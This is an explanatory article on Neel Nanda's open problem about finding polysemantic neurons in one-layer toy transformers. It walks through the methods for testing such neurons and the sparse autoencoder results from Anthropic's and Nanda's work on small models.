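# Finding and analysing polysemantic neurons in small toy transformers

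## What did Nanda's problem ask?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a trained neural network's weights what procedure it carries out. In December 2022, Neel Nanda, a researcher in the field, published a list of 200 open problems, written mainly for newcomers. In the two sentences of Problem 1.7, Nanda asks whether readers can find any polysemantic neurons in Neuroscope, a website he had built, and tells them to "try to explore what's up with this". A polysemantic neuron is a single unit of a network that responds to several unrelated things, such as French text and Python import statements.

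Nanda graded every problem from A to D. An A is a good first problem, which he guessed would take a few days to two weeks once the reader had some basic skills. A B is still open to beginners but will probably take several weeks. A C could fill an internship of two or three months, and a D is an ambitious idea that still needs planning. He graded problem 1.7 "A-B". Nanda used ranges where a problem has an easy and a hard version, or where the depth of investigation can vary a lot, and both seem to apply here. Finding a neuron that looks polysemantic mostly takes browsing, but there is no obvious point at which to stop explaining it. He also starred the problems that excited him most, but did not star 1.7.

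### From text to a neuron

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words and word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the software library Nanda wrote for this kind of work, shows that "paragraph" is one token, "tokenized" is two, and "how" with a space in front is a different token from "how" without one. For each token the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers), which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. At the end the model converts the vector into logits, one score for every token that could come next, and the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens. After "The cat sat on the mat." its smallest version gives "The" a probability of about 12%.

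A layer of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, usually has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "cream" can come to include the fact that the previous token was "ice". The MLP layer then works on each position separately. It is a row of neurons, all doing the same small calculation. A neuron takes the dot product of the residual vector r with an input vector u of its own, adds a constant b, and applies an activation function f:

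a = f(u · r + b)

The number a is the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron adds its output vector v, multiplied by a, to the residual stream. The output of the MLP layer is the sum of these scaled vectors over all neurons, plus a constant vector.

One of Nanda's examples of this arrangement is a neuron for "ice cream". Neither word is enough alone, since ice can be on a road and cream can be for the face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "ice" as the previous token and "cream" as the current one each add 4 to u · r, and that b is −6. With only one of them present, the total is −2, which GELU, a common activation function, turns into about −0.05. With both, the total is 2, and GELU gives about 1.95. The neuron is therefore active on "ice cream" and close to zero on everything else. Its output vector can then raise the logits of "sundae", "cone" and "parlour" at once.

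### Features and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents internally. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda admits that the idea is fuzzy and explains it mostly by example: this text is Python code, this text is a Bible verse, this token is the last one in "Eiffel Tower". His working hypothesis is that features are directions in activation space. Directions suit a network, which does little besides adding and multiplying, because one layer can write a feature by adding a vector and a later layer can read it with a dot product.

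If each feature's direction were also a neuron, a researcher could label the neurons one at a time. There is some reason to hope for this, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons more natural units of the layer than arbitrary directions. Also, if two features share a neuron, the presence of one disturbs any calculation about the other. Nanda thinks the one-feature-per-neuron picture is mostly right for Inceptionv1, an image classifier that earlier researchers studied in detail, but "at best only slightly true for transformers".

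A monosemantic neuron fits that picture because it responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several and does not fit. Polysemanticity depends on what a neuron responds to, not on how many logits it raises. The ice cream neuron above raises three different logits, but it is monosemantic because all three predictions follow from the one feature it responds to.

To see why this is puzzling, suppose the same neuron also became active on Python import statements. The model would add the same vector v in both places, which would raise the score for "sundae" in the middle of a program. Unless something else cancels this increase, the model makes worse predictions. A one-layer model has no later layer to correct the error, so the correction has to come from the other terms of the same sum: the other neurons, the attention output, or the token's own starting vector.

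The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A layer that represents 10,000 features with 2,048 neurons has to share neurons between features. But polysemanticity is observable, and it can occur without superposition, its proposed cause. For example, if one feature produces the activations (2, 1) in two neurons and a second feature produces (1, 2), both neurons respond to both features and are therefore polysemantic, even though there are as many neurons as features. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore completes only the first half of problem 1.7.

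### The models and the website

Nanda trained 12 toy language models to go with the list. They are transformers trained on real text, as large models are, but they have only one to four layers. There are three models of each size. One is attention-only, with no MLP layers and so no neurons in the sense that matters here. The other two have MLP layers, one with GELU and one with SoLU (softmax linear unit), an activation function that the AI company Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret. According to TransformerLens, models with the same number of layers started from the same random weights and were trained on the same text in the same order. Comparing the one-layer GELU and SoLU models, gelu-1l and solu-1l, therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the activation function.

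The model gelu-1l has a residual stream of 512 numbers and a single MLP layer of 2,048 neurons. That is four times the width of the residual stream, the default in TransformerLens' *HookedTransformerConfig*. Nanda trained the model on 22 billion tokens, 80% of them web text from a dataset called C4 and 20% Python code. A patient person could look at every neuron in gelu-1l. Even the smallest GPT-2, which is no longer considered a large model, has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 neurons in all.

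The mixture of training data also helps with problem 1.7. Whether two things are "unrelated" is partly subjective. Someone could argue that cookery and chemistry belong together, for example, but it is much harder to argue that a Python keyword and a phrase from a lifestyle blog are the same feature.

Readers were supposed to look in Neuroscope. To build it, Nanda ran each model over a large amount of text, recorded how active every neuron was on every token, and kept the passages with the highest values. Every neuron has its own page showing these top dataset examples. Neuron 456 in the one-layer SoLU model, for example, is most active on "the" after "love", in what look like the comment sections of arts and crafts blogs. That is a strangely narrow role for one of the model's 2,048 neurons, so it may do other things too. We can't tell from its page, because top examples cover only the strongest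 activations. Nanda called the technique "somewhat unreliable but useful".

### Why use models this small?

The problem asks about small models because they are easier to analyse. People can read both the text that goes in and the next-token predictions that come out, and a small model has less in between. One-layer models are easier still, because there are no later layers to use a neuron's output in ways that are hard to trace. The output goes straight to the logits, apart from a final rescaling of the whole vector, so a researcher can multiply the neuron's output vector v by the last weight matrix to see which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely.

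Nanda raised the objection that people ultimately care about real models, ideally very large ones, rather than one-layer transformers. He called this "a pretty valid objection" but gave two reasons to study small models anyway. They may contain mechanisms that recur in large models. Working on them may also teach researchers which concepts and tools are useful, although he was less sure of this and noted that some techniques that work well in toy models carry over less well to real ones.

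His main evidence for the first answer is the induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. Nanda and his colleagues found it in two-layer attention-only models, and afterwards in every model they examined. Because this result concerns attention, it only indirectly supports the hope that the *neurons* of a tiny model resemble those of a big one, which is what problem 1.7 would need. Nanda guessed that the lessons generalise enough to make the work worthwhile, provided that people also test how far they do, and added that he would learn something from being proven wrong too.

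Nanda remarked that the field did not yet have "a single published example of a fully understood transformer neuron", in a model of any size. Sending beginners to look at neurons in a one-layer model was therefore reasonable, whether or not the findings would generalise.

### The problems around it

Problem 1.7 belongs to a short group on understanding neurons, and the problems near it help clarify what Nanda had in mind. Problem 1.6, also graded A-B, is to look through the toy models' Neuroscope pages for any interesting neurons. Problem 1.1, which is harder (B-C) and starred, is to see how far one can get in "really deeply reverse engineering" one neuron in a one-layer model. In Problem 1.8, Nanda asks whether a regular expression (a formal pattern for matching text) or some other short piece of code can reproduce a neuron's behaviour, and suggests running the code over a lot of text to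 compare the two.

Polysemantic neurons make both 1.1 and 1.8 harder. A regular expression written for one meaning misses every activation for another, and an account of the weights that explains only one meaning is incomplete. Problem 1.7 can be read as a request to study the cases where attempts at these two problems fail.

The wording "what's up with this" is vague, but other entries in the list make parts of the question more specific. Several appear in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a searchable version of the list by a contributor called Kunvar. Problem 4.29 is to take a polysemantic neuron in a one-layer model and work out how the model determines which feature is present, which is the "sundae" difficulty described above. Problem 4.31 is to take one feature of such a neuron and find every other neuron that represents it, to see whether few or many neurons do. Problem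 6.37 uses the mixed training data to look for neurons that look monosemantic on Python code alone, or on web text alone, but turn out to be polysemantic when the two are combined.

### What became of the problem

Jay Bailey, a reader of the list, made a spreadsheet of all the problems to help people find one to work on and, as Bailey explained in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, avoid duplicating each other's work. The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* has one column for finished work and another for work in progress. Both are empty for problem 1.7 and the rest of the group on understanding neurons (1.1 to 1.8), although people kept adding entries elsewhere, and somebody signed up for problem 1.9 in May 2025. Kunvar's version lists no work on 1.7 either and grades it simply A.

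The spreadsheet records no answer to problem 1.7, but this is limited evidence that none exists, because the spreadsheet depends on people reporting their work. Someone who spent a weekend on Neuroscope and found three polysemantic neurons may not have thought the result worth reporting. Researchers could also answer much of the question without having heard of the problem.

Nanda's view of the list also changed. He later added a note to the companion post about superposition, saying that work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "substantially changes the landscape of what problems matter here". SAEs are small networks that try to split a layer's activations into separate features. In July 2024 he stopped recommending the list as a reliable source of problems, giving the absence of SAEs as his example of how dated it was. He was later one of many contributors to a field-wide successor, *Open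 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

The materials are less out of date than the list. The weights of both one-layer models are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the names *GELU_1L512W_C4_Code* and *SoLU_1L512W_C4_Code*, and the SoLU model has had about 23,000 downloads there in a single month. TransformerLens has reached version 3, and the old command for loading models still works, though the developers now discourage it. The library's official demo still lists Neuroscope as a resource, and Neuronpedia, a later reference site of the same kind, started out with Neuroscope's data. Problem 1.7 can also be attempted without Neuroscope. With the weights and similar text, a few lines of code will record a neuron's activation on every token and sort the passages, including those with weaker activations that the website left out.

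## How can a neuron be shown to be polysemantic?

A neuron is polysemantic if it is active on at least two kinds of text and no single property of the text accounts for both. Recording activations is enough to check the first condition. The second takes judgement, because someone may later think of a connection between them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, discuss a neuron active on images of cat heads, cat paws and the fronts of cars. They cannot rule out that these have something deep in common, but think it simpler to suppose that the network grouped unrelated features together.

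Strong evidence of a second meaning is enough to show that a neuron is polysemantic. Proving that a neuron is monosemantic is harder. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that this requires ruling out every rare feature the neuron might also respond to, which could take a search through billions of tokens.

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Read the top dataset examples and note every pattern in them, including the less common ones.
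2. Sample further examples from the whole range of activations.
3. Group the examples, write a hypothesis for each group, and try to break it by editing the text.
4. Where possible, write a short program that recognises the hypothesised kind of text, and compare its output with the neuron's activations on a large body of text.
5. Work out which next tokens the neuron makes more likely, and check whether they suit each group.

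Most of these steps come from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer model. It applies the later steps mainly to features from a sparse autoencoder, but they also work for neurons.

### Sampling and testing

Bricken and colleagues divide the range between zero and a neuron's highest activation into 11 intervals of equal width and sample examples evenly across them. If the highest activation is 11, about as many examples come from between 0 and 1 as from between 10 and 11. They chose this method because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples and show other meanings only at lower activations. A random sample of tokens would contain mostly zeros and weak activations, while a list of top examples covers little more than the highest interval.

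What a neuron seems to respond to can also depend on the text used to test it. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that one neuron in BERT, an earlier language model, seemed to respond to song lyrics in one dataset, historical events in Wikipedia, and descriptions of taking objects out of containers in a collection of books. It therefore makes sense to sample both web text and Python code when studying Nanda's toy models.

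Editing the text helps to get the hypotheses right. Suppose a neuron is active at the end of "Eiffel Tower", which the tokenizer splits into four tokens: " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". Deleting "Eiffel" stops the activation, but the neuron may depend on only some of those tokens, and replacing them one at a time will show which. Hypotheses can also be too narrow, which is more dangerous because two narrow descriptions of one broad feature look like two features. For example, a neuron active on forks and spoons may respond to cutlery in general.

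The program in step 4 is a computable proxy, a formula that replaces the reader's judgement about what kind of text something is. For a string s and a context such as Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues compute

log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

The score, ln(P(s | context) / P(s)), is positive when the string s is more likely in a given context than in the training text as a whole. It is easy to calculate for scripts because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, assigns each script its own blocks of numbers. By Bayes' rule, the ratio for Arabic equals P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). About 0.13% of the tokens in the training data are Arabic, so a string of only Arabic characters scores ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6. If the string contains other characters, 10⁻¹⁰ replaces the 1, and the score falls to about −16. For base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with 64 characters, each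 permitted character is given a probability of 1/64.

A proxy lets researchers measure a neuron's precision (the share of its active tokens that belong to the context) and recall (the share of the context's tokens on which it is active). A polysemantic neuron can have high recall for one of its meanings, but its precision will be low because of the others. A neuron for one broader feature gives the same result. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that distinguished the titles of scientific papers from other tokens almost perfectly by the usual summary score. In raw counts, however, paper titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, so the neuron seems to have a single meaning, broader than the one the researchers had tested for.

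### From a neuron to the logits

Step 5 is simplest in a one-layer model, where a neuron's output goes almost straight to the logits. Leaving aside the final rescaling, called LayerNorm, a neuron with activation a and output vector v adds

a · v W_U

to the logits, where W_U is the model's last weight matrix, known as the unembedding matrix. The product v W_U is a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary, and it is the same whatever the text. Sorting it shows which next tokens the neuron promotes and which it suppresses. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so Bricken and colleagues shift each list to make its median zero.

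LayerNorm makes this formula approximate. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The subtraction and the constants are the same linear operations everywhere, so the formula can include them exactly. It can't do the same for the standard deviation, which depends on everything else the model has added to the vector at that position. If the standard deviation is 2 in one passage and 4 in another, the same activation moves the logits half as far in the second. Bricken and colleagues therefore use v π L W_U, where π removes the mean and L is a fixed diagonal matrix that approximates the scaling. Dividing everything by one number does not change the order of the tokens, so the ranking of tokens is more reliable than the sizes of the effects on their logits.

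Ablation avoids the approximation by setting the neuron to zero and running the model again to see where its predictions get worse. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated a neuron that responds to French text in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the loss (a measure of prediction error) rose by an average of 8% on French and hardly changed on other text. If a neuron has several meanings that affect the model's predictions, ablating it should raise the loss on several kinds of text.

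### Three neurons from Anthropic's model

Bricken and colleagues studied a smaller model than gelu-1l, with 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. It was trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Neurons with no obvious single meaning are common in this model, and a human rater could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron.

One neuron in this model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. It is a convincing example of polysemanticity because it is hard to think of a natural property that picks out these four kinds of text and little else. The first three all have unusual punctuation and might be grouped as "not ordinary prose", but plenty of Korean text is ordinary prose. A rule broad enough for all four would presumably also cover Russian novels and Python code, and so predict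 that the neuron responds to them too.

A/neurons/489, a neuron in model A, responds to several non-English languages, so it could be detecting the single property of not being English. Bricken and colleagues found it by searching for the neuron whose activations best matched a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up only a small fraction of its active examples, but this is weak evidence against a single property, because Arabic is so rare in the data that the same would be true of a neuron equally active on every foreign language. The neuron's effects on the logits are better evidence. Many of the tokens it promotes most are Russian or Korean, while its effect on Arabic tokens is only slightly positive overall and sometimes negative. A general "not English" neuron should probably promote Arabic as well, so this one looks more like a mixture of particular languages. One could check this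 by measuring what share of each language's tokens activate the neuron.

The case is weaker for A/neurons/470, which responds to base64, code, HTML labels and parts of URLs, among other things. These are all text for computers, and they overlap, since URLs can contain base64 and HTML contains URLs. The neuron promotes base64 tokens somewhat, but it has a larger effect on others, such as filename endings, that would be poor predictions inside a base64 string. This suggests that the neuron is not specifically about base64, but a single "computer text" feature could reasonably promote all of these tokens, so it does not show that the neuron is polysemantic. A useful test would be to run the neuron on another kind of computer text, such as server logs. If it is inactive there, the single-feature explanation becomes much less plausible.

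### What top examples missed in SoLU models

A year earlier, Elhage and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had judged neurons by their top examples alone. They compared ordinary transformers with SoLU versions at five sizes, from one layer to 64, using 60 neurons from each model. Some of these researchers evaluated the neurons themselves, without knowing which model each came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron, typically looking at 20 passages, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they marked about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. At 64 layers, the figures were closer, at 33% and 42%.

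This criterion misses a lot of polysemanticity. A neuron can pass even if a fifth of its strongest activations are on something unrelated and it has any number of other meanings at lower activations. One evaluator, who seems to have been less willing to ignore weak activations, passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, compared with about 40% for the other two. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that neurons that are monosemantic when strongly active would tend to be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made this look less likely.

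The study did check the output weights of one neuron in the one-layer SoLU model, which appears to be active precisely on base64. Multiplied by the unembedding matrix, these weights promote mixed-case tokens that rarely occur in words and suppress English words. This neuron looks much cleaner than A/neurons/470, and the agreement between its input and output makes the base64 interpretation fairly solid. But that agreement doesn't rule out other meanings at lower activations, which can be particularly well hidden in SoLU models.

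SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, a positive share that is larger for larger inputs and adds up to 1 over the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

On its own, this made the models perform much worse, so Elhage and colleagues added an extra LayerNorm after it. Here is what the two operations do in a layer of four neurons, ignoring LayerNorm's learned constants:

| Input to the layer | After SoLU | After the extra LayerNorm |
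|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

In the top row, a feature has a neuron to itself, and SoLU leaves it almost unchanged. In the bottom row, the feature is spread over all four neurons. SoLU shrinks it, but LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 0.19 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.25, so the rest of the model receives exactly the original values. Elhage and colleagues interpreted the activations before LayerNorm, where the spread-out feature is easy to overlook.

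They found signs of this in a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, examples that didn't fit were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but they thought the effect was too striking to be an accident.

Nanda's solu-1l has the same extra LayerNorm, so if the passages on a neuron's Neuroscope page all share one theme, that is weak evidence that the neuron is monosemantic. Each page shows the 20 passages that activate the neuron most. A feature spread across several neurons will rarely appear among them, even if the activations are measured after LayerNorm, because a feature with its own neuron still produces a larger activation there. A better way to find the neuron's other meanings is to run the model on new text,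 record the neuron's activations after LayerNorm and read the weaker examples. Someone who just wants to find a polysemantic neuron quickly should probably start with gelu-1l.

### A neuron that passed a narrow test

Proxies can also mislead if the comparison text is too narrow. Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia models for neurons that respond to one of 21 two-word phrases, such as "prime factors" or "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. They found many neurons that did this almost perfectly. When they ran the models on a much wider range of text, the same neurons were active on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

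Their main example is neuron 111 in the second layer of Pythia-70M. It is active on "factors" after "prime", on "Coven" after "International" (presumably the start of "Covenant"), and on other short sequences with no apparent connection in topic or grammar. Someone who looked only at its top examples would have called it a neuron for a German word fragment, because over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 were the letters "he" in German words starting with "Schönhe".

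### Separating the meanings automatically

Reading hundreds of examples for every neuron is slow, so several newer methods group the examples automatically. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, multiplies the neuron's input vector u entry by entry with the vector r that the MLP layer receives. He calls the resulting vector the neuron embedding. Its entries add up to the dot product of u and r, which determines the neuron's activation. Take a neuron with u = (1, 1, 0) and two texts with r = (3, 0, 9) and r = (0, 3, 9). The dot product is 3 in both cases, so the activations are identical. The vectors r are very similar because both contain a large third entry, which the neuron ignores. But the neuron embeddings, (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), share no nonzero entries, so the neuron is active for a different reason in each text.

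Foote grouped these embeddings for neurons in GPT-2 small, using examples that reached at least 75% of a neuron's maximum activation. One neuron had six groups, but two of them concerned numbers of events, so separate groups need not be unrelated features. In another neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered examples of a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1. At that ratio, a random sample of 20 examples would miss the rarer behaviour about two-thirds of the time. The method needs only the model's weights and activations, so it would be easy to try on gelu-1l, ideally with a threshold below 75%.

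Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, group the texts by their general meaning instead. They take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sort them into five clusters, and have a language model describe each cluster. The less similar the five descriptions are, the more polysemantic they consider the neuron. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier researchers had labelled "possibly monosemantic", received descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. (Quantities and articles are perhaps not so far apart, since "an hour" is both.)

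To test the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues generated new text to fit each one and measured how well the neuron's activations separated that text from control text, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an older method that gives only one description. But the average over all five was 0.65, which suggests that many of the descriptions do not pick out text that activates the neuron much. Five descriptions are therefore not evidence of five meanings. The comparison with human judgement was small, with one co-author rating six cases.

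*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Nanda's similarly named website, lets the number of groups vary. Language-model agents draft a description of the neuron, split it into separate conditions, group these, and then revise one explanation per group according to how well it predicts the neuron's activations. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revision improved the predictions in every layer tested. However, better predictions don't establish whether the meanings are unrelated. One example in the paper separates "contextual causation" from "prepositional usage", which could easily overlap in a word like "from".

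Many recent models need a further step because their neurons have gates. A gated neuron computes two dot products, passes one of them (the gate) through an activation function, and multiplies the results. Each of the two can be positive or negative, and *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) shows separate examples for all four combinations. In one OLMo-7B neuron, the clearest pattern appeared when both were negative, where the next word was often "again", as in "once again". Those activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's overall maximum was 3.48, so a Neuroscope-style list of top activations would have left them out. Nanda's toy models have no gates, so a single ranking of each neuron's activations is enough.

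## What do sparse autoencoders find in these models?

Unlike the methods described so far, which divide one neuron's activations into meanings, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a whole layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. If those features are accurate, a polysemantic neuron is one that takes part in several unrelated features.

### How an SAE works

Let x be the list of activations of all the neurons in an MLP layer on one token. The SAE approximates it as

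x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here b is a constant vector, and d_i is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1 with one entry per neuron. The directions are the same for every token. The number f_i(x) is the feature's activation on this token, which is zero for most features. If a feature has an activation of 5 and its direction has the entry 0.2 at some neuron, the feature adds 1 to that neuron's activation.

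An encoder calculates the feature activations:

f_i(x) = ReLU( e_i · (x − b) + c_i )

The vector e_i and the constant c_i are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron in an MLP layer does the same kind of calculation, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues chose this design. They worried that stronger algorithms might extract features that the language model itself cannot access.

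Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average, where x̂ is the SAE's approximation of x:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The squared error is small when the approximation is good. The other term, called an L1 penalty, is small when few features are active and their activations are low. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction, without becoming any sparser.

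An SAE usually has more features than the layer has neurons, which seems to make the task impossible, since infinitely many combinations of features then produce the same x. Sparsity is what makes it possible. Take a layer with two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose b is zero and only feature 2 is active, with an activation of 2, so that x = (−1, 1.73). The three directions add up to zero, so activations of (1, 3, 1) would give the same x as the correct answer, (0, 2, 0), but their penalty would be 5λ instead of 2λ. A simple encoder can also find the correct answer, because the dot products of x with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

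This works less well when several features are active at once. If features 1 and 2 both have an activation of 2, the same encoder returns (1, 1, 0) instead of (2, 2, 0). A layer with hundreds of neurons has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, so a few active features interfere with each other much less than they do here.

### An Arabic feature in a one-layer model

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied this method to the one-layer model with 512 neurons from the previous section. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries (sets of learned features) ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. They mostly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 features, or eight per neuron. They left out 168 features that were never active in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 that were active on less than one token in a million.

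One of the remaining features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The feature also misses some Arabic. For example, it is often inactive on the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature is active.

No neuron does the same job as the Arabic-script feature. When Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script, they found only one passage. Someone browsing Neuroscope-style pages would probably never have suspected that the model had learned anything about Arabic. The feature's direction has 27 entries of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest are negative, so the feature lowers the activations of those three neurons.

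Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model on the same data, starting from different random weights, and trained an SAE on it. This SAE also has an Arabic feature, and its activations have a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. The features therefore did not arise by chance in one training run, although they could still reflect the text that both models learned from.

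### How interpretable is a typical feature?

Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic feature because it is easy to check, so they also compared random features with random neurons. One of them scored both out of 14 without knowing which was which. The score depended on how well a single interpretation fitted the examples and the promoted tokens, how specific it was, and how confident the rater felt. The median neuron scored 0. The median feature interval (one slice of a feature's activation range) scored 12, and they considered anything above about 8 quite interpretable. These results come from one rater and 162 features and neurons in total.

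"Towards Monosemanticity" used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to test the features' effects on the logits. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the feature would promote particular tokens that Claude had not yet seen. The feature does promote half of these tokens, so guessing would give 50%. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons. I consider this some of the best evidence in the paper, because the SAE's training uses only the layer's activations and never the model's predictions.

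Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's approximation worsens the model's predictions only 21% as much as removing the layer. By this measure, the 4,096 features recover 79% of what the layer contributes, and the largest dictionary recovers 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues regard these percentages as overestimates, because a model with its MLP layer removed is an especially poor baseline. They could reach similar percentages by training a new model with a small MLP layer.

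### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary can have more features for the same subject. A dictionary of 512 features has one for base64. With 4,096 there are three, which respond mainly to letters, to digits, and to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 there are many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

The split between letters and digits reflects a real difference in which tokens come next. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token with a single digit is almost never followed by another digit. The digit feature therefore promotes much the same tokens as the letter feature, except for digits. Other splits are harder to explain. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

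Feature splitting makes it difficult to count a neuron's meanings. A neuron that takes part in one base64 feature in the smallest dictionary might take part in three in the next larger one, even though the neuron has not changed. It is safer to group related features first and then count the unrelated groups the neuron belongs to.

### From features back to neurons

The SAE's formula also holds for each neuron separately. If d_i,n is the entry for neuron n in the direction of feature i, the neuron's activation is

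x_n ≈ b_n + Σ f_i(x) d_i,n

On any token, the largest terms of this sum show which features account for the neuron's activation. Repeating this over a lot of text would give a list of candidate meanings. A quicker but cruder approach looks only at the directions. Nanda (2023) did this for gelu-1l in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*.

Nanda's SAE had 16,384 features, again eight per neuron. It recovered 92% of the layer's contribution, whereas fixing every neuron at its average activation recovered 25%. Of the first eight ordinary features he looked at, six seemed interpretable. To see how widely each feature is spread, he squared the entries of its direction and calculated what share of the total came from the largest entry and from the next nine. A direction of (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0, ...), for example, has 64% in one neuron and 36% in another. He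 then sorted the features into three groups:

| Group | Criterion | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over many neurons | Top ten neurons hold less than 35% | 92.1% |
| Mostly one neuron | Top neuron holds over 35%, next nine under 10% | 3.9% |
| Roughly two to ten neurons | All other features | 4.0% |

Nanda found this surprising because he had expected many features to use only a few neurons. If most features are spread over many neurons, then most neurons take part in many features, though each neuron's part may be small. A feature spread evenly over 400 neurons has entries of 0.05, so even at an activation of 5 it changes each neuron by only 0.25. Such features would be easy to miss in a neuron's top examples.

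Nanda called the measure behind the 92% crude, and its cut-offs are loose, since a feature can count as "mostly one neuron" with only 36% of its squared weight there. He also could not rule out that the SAE had learned noisy versions of features that really use fewer neurons. He left out about 60% of the SAE's features because they were active on fewer than one token in 10,000 and almost all of them had the same encoder direction. The percentages therefore describe about 6,500 features, of which roughly 250 are mostly in one neuron. A bug also let the lengths of the directions drift from 1, which he thought might have affected his other results.

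Another problem is that much of a direction may not matter to the model. The MLP layer maps its 2,048 activations to 512 numbers, so three-quarters of the dimensions of activation space have no effect on the output. The SAE has to reconstruct them too, and some of the spread that Nanda measured may lie in them. The spread also doesn't mean that neurons are irrelevant, since for almost all features a few entries stood out more than they would in a random direction.

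### Neuron 703

These directions are easy to misread, as one neuron in a two-layer model shows. The model was trained on TinyStories, a dataset of short, simple stories, and an SAE for its second MLP layer has 32,768 features. Neuron 703 has the largest entry in 475 of them, while many other neurons have the largest entry in only a few.

Neuron 703 may have more or fewer than 475 meanings, because the count only records how often it has the largest entry in a feature's direction. That entry can be small. If 400 neurons have entries of about 0.05 and neuron 703 has 0.051, it comes first with only 0.26% of the squared weight. A neuron whose activations vary a lot will probably come first often, whatever it responds to. The features also overlap, with several for "Once upon a time" and several for excited sentences that end in an exclamation mark. The count could also miss real meanings, because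 a neuron can contribute strongly to a feature without being its largest component.

Neuron 703 may well be polysemantic, since its features also include verbs ending in "-ing" and various objects. But the features that were easiest to label had little of their weight in this neuron, and those with the most weight in it were harder to interpret. Settling the question would require calculating how much each feature adds to the neuron's activation on real text, and reading the passages where the neuron is active.

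### Do the features belong to the model?

An SAE might find interpretable features because text itself has a sparse structure, regardless of what the language model has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Claude's accuracy in judging which tokens a feature promoted fell to chance. However, when Claude predicted activations from its explanations, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's, because single-token features are easy to explain.

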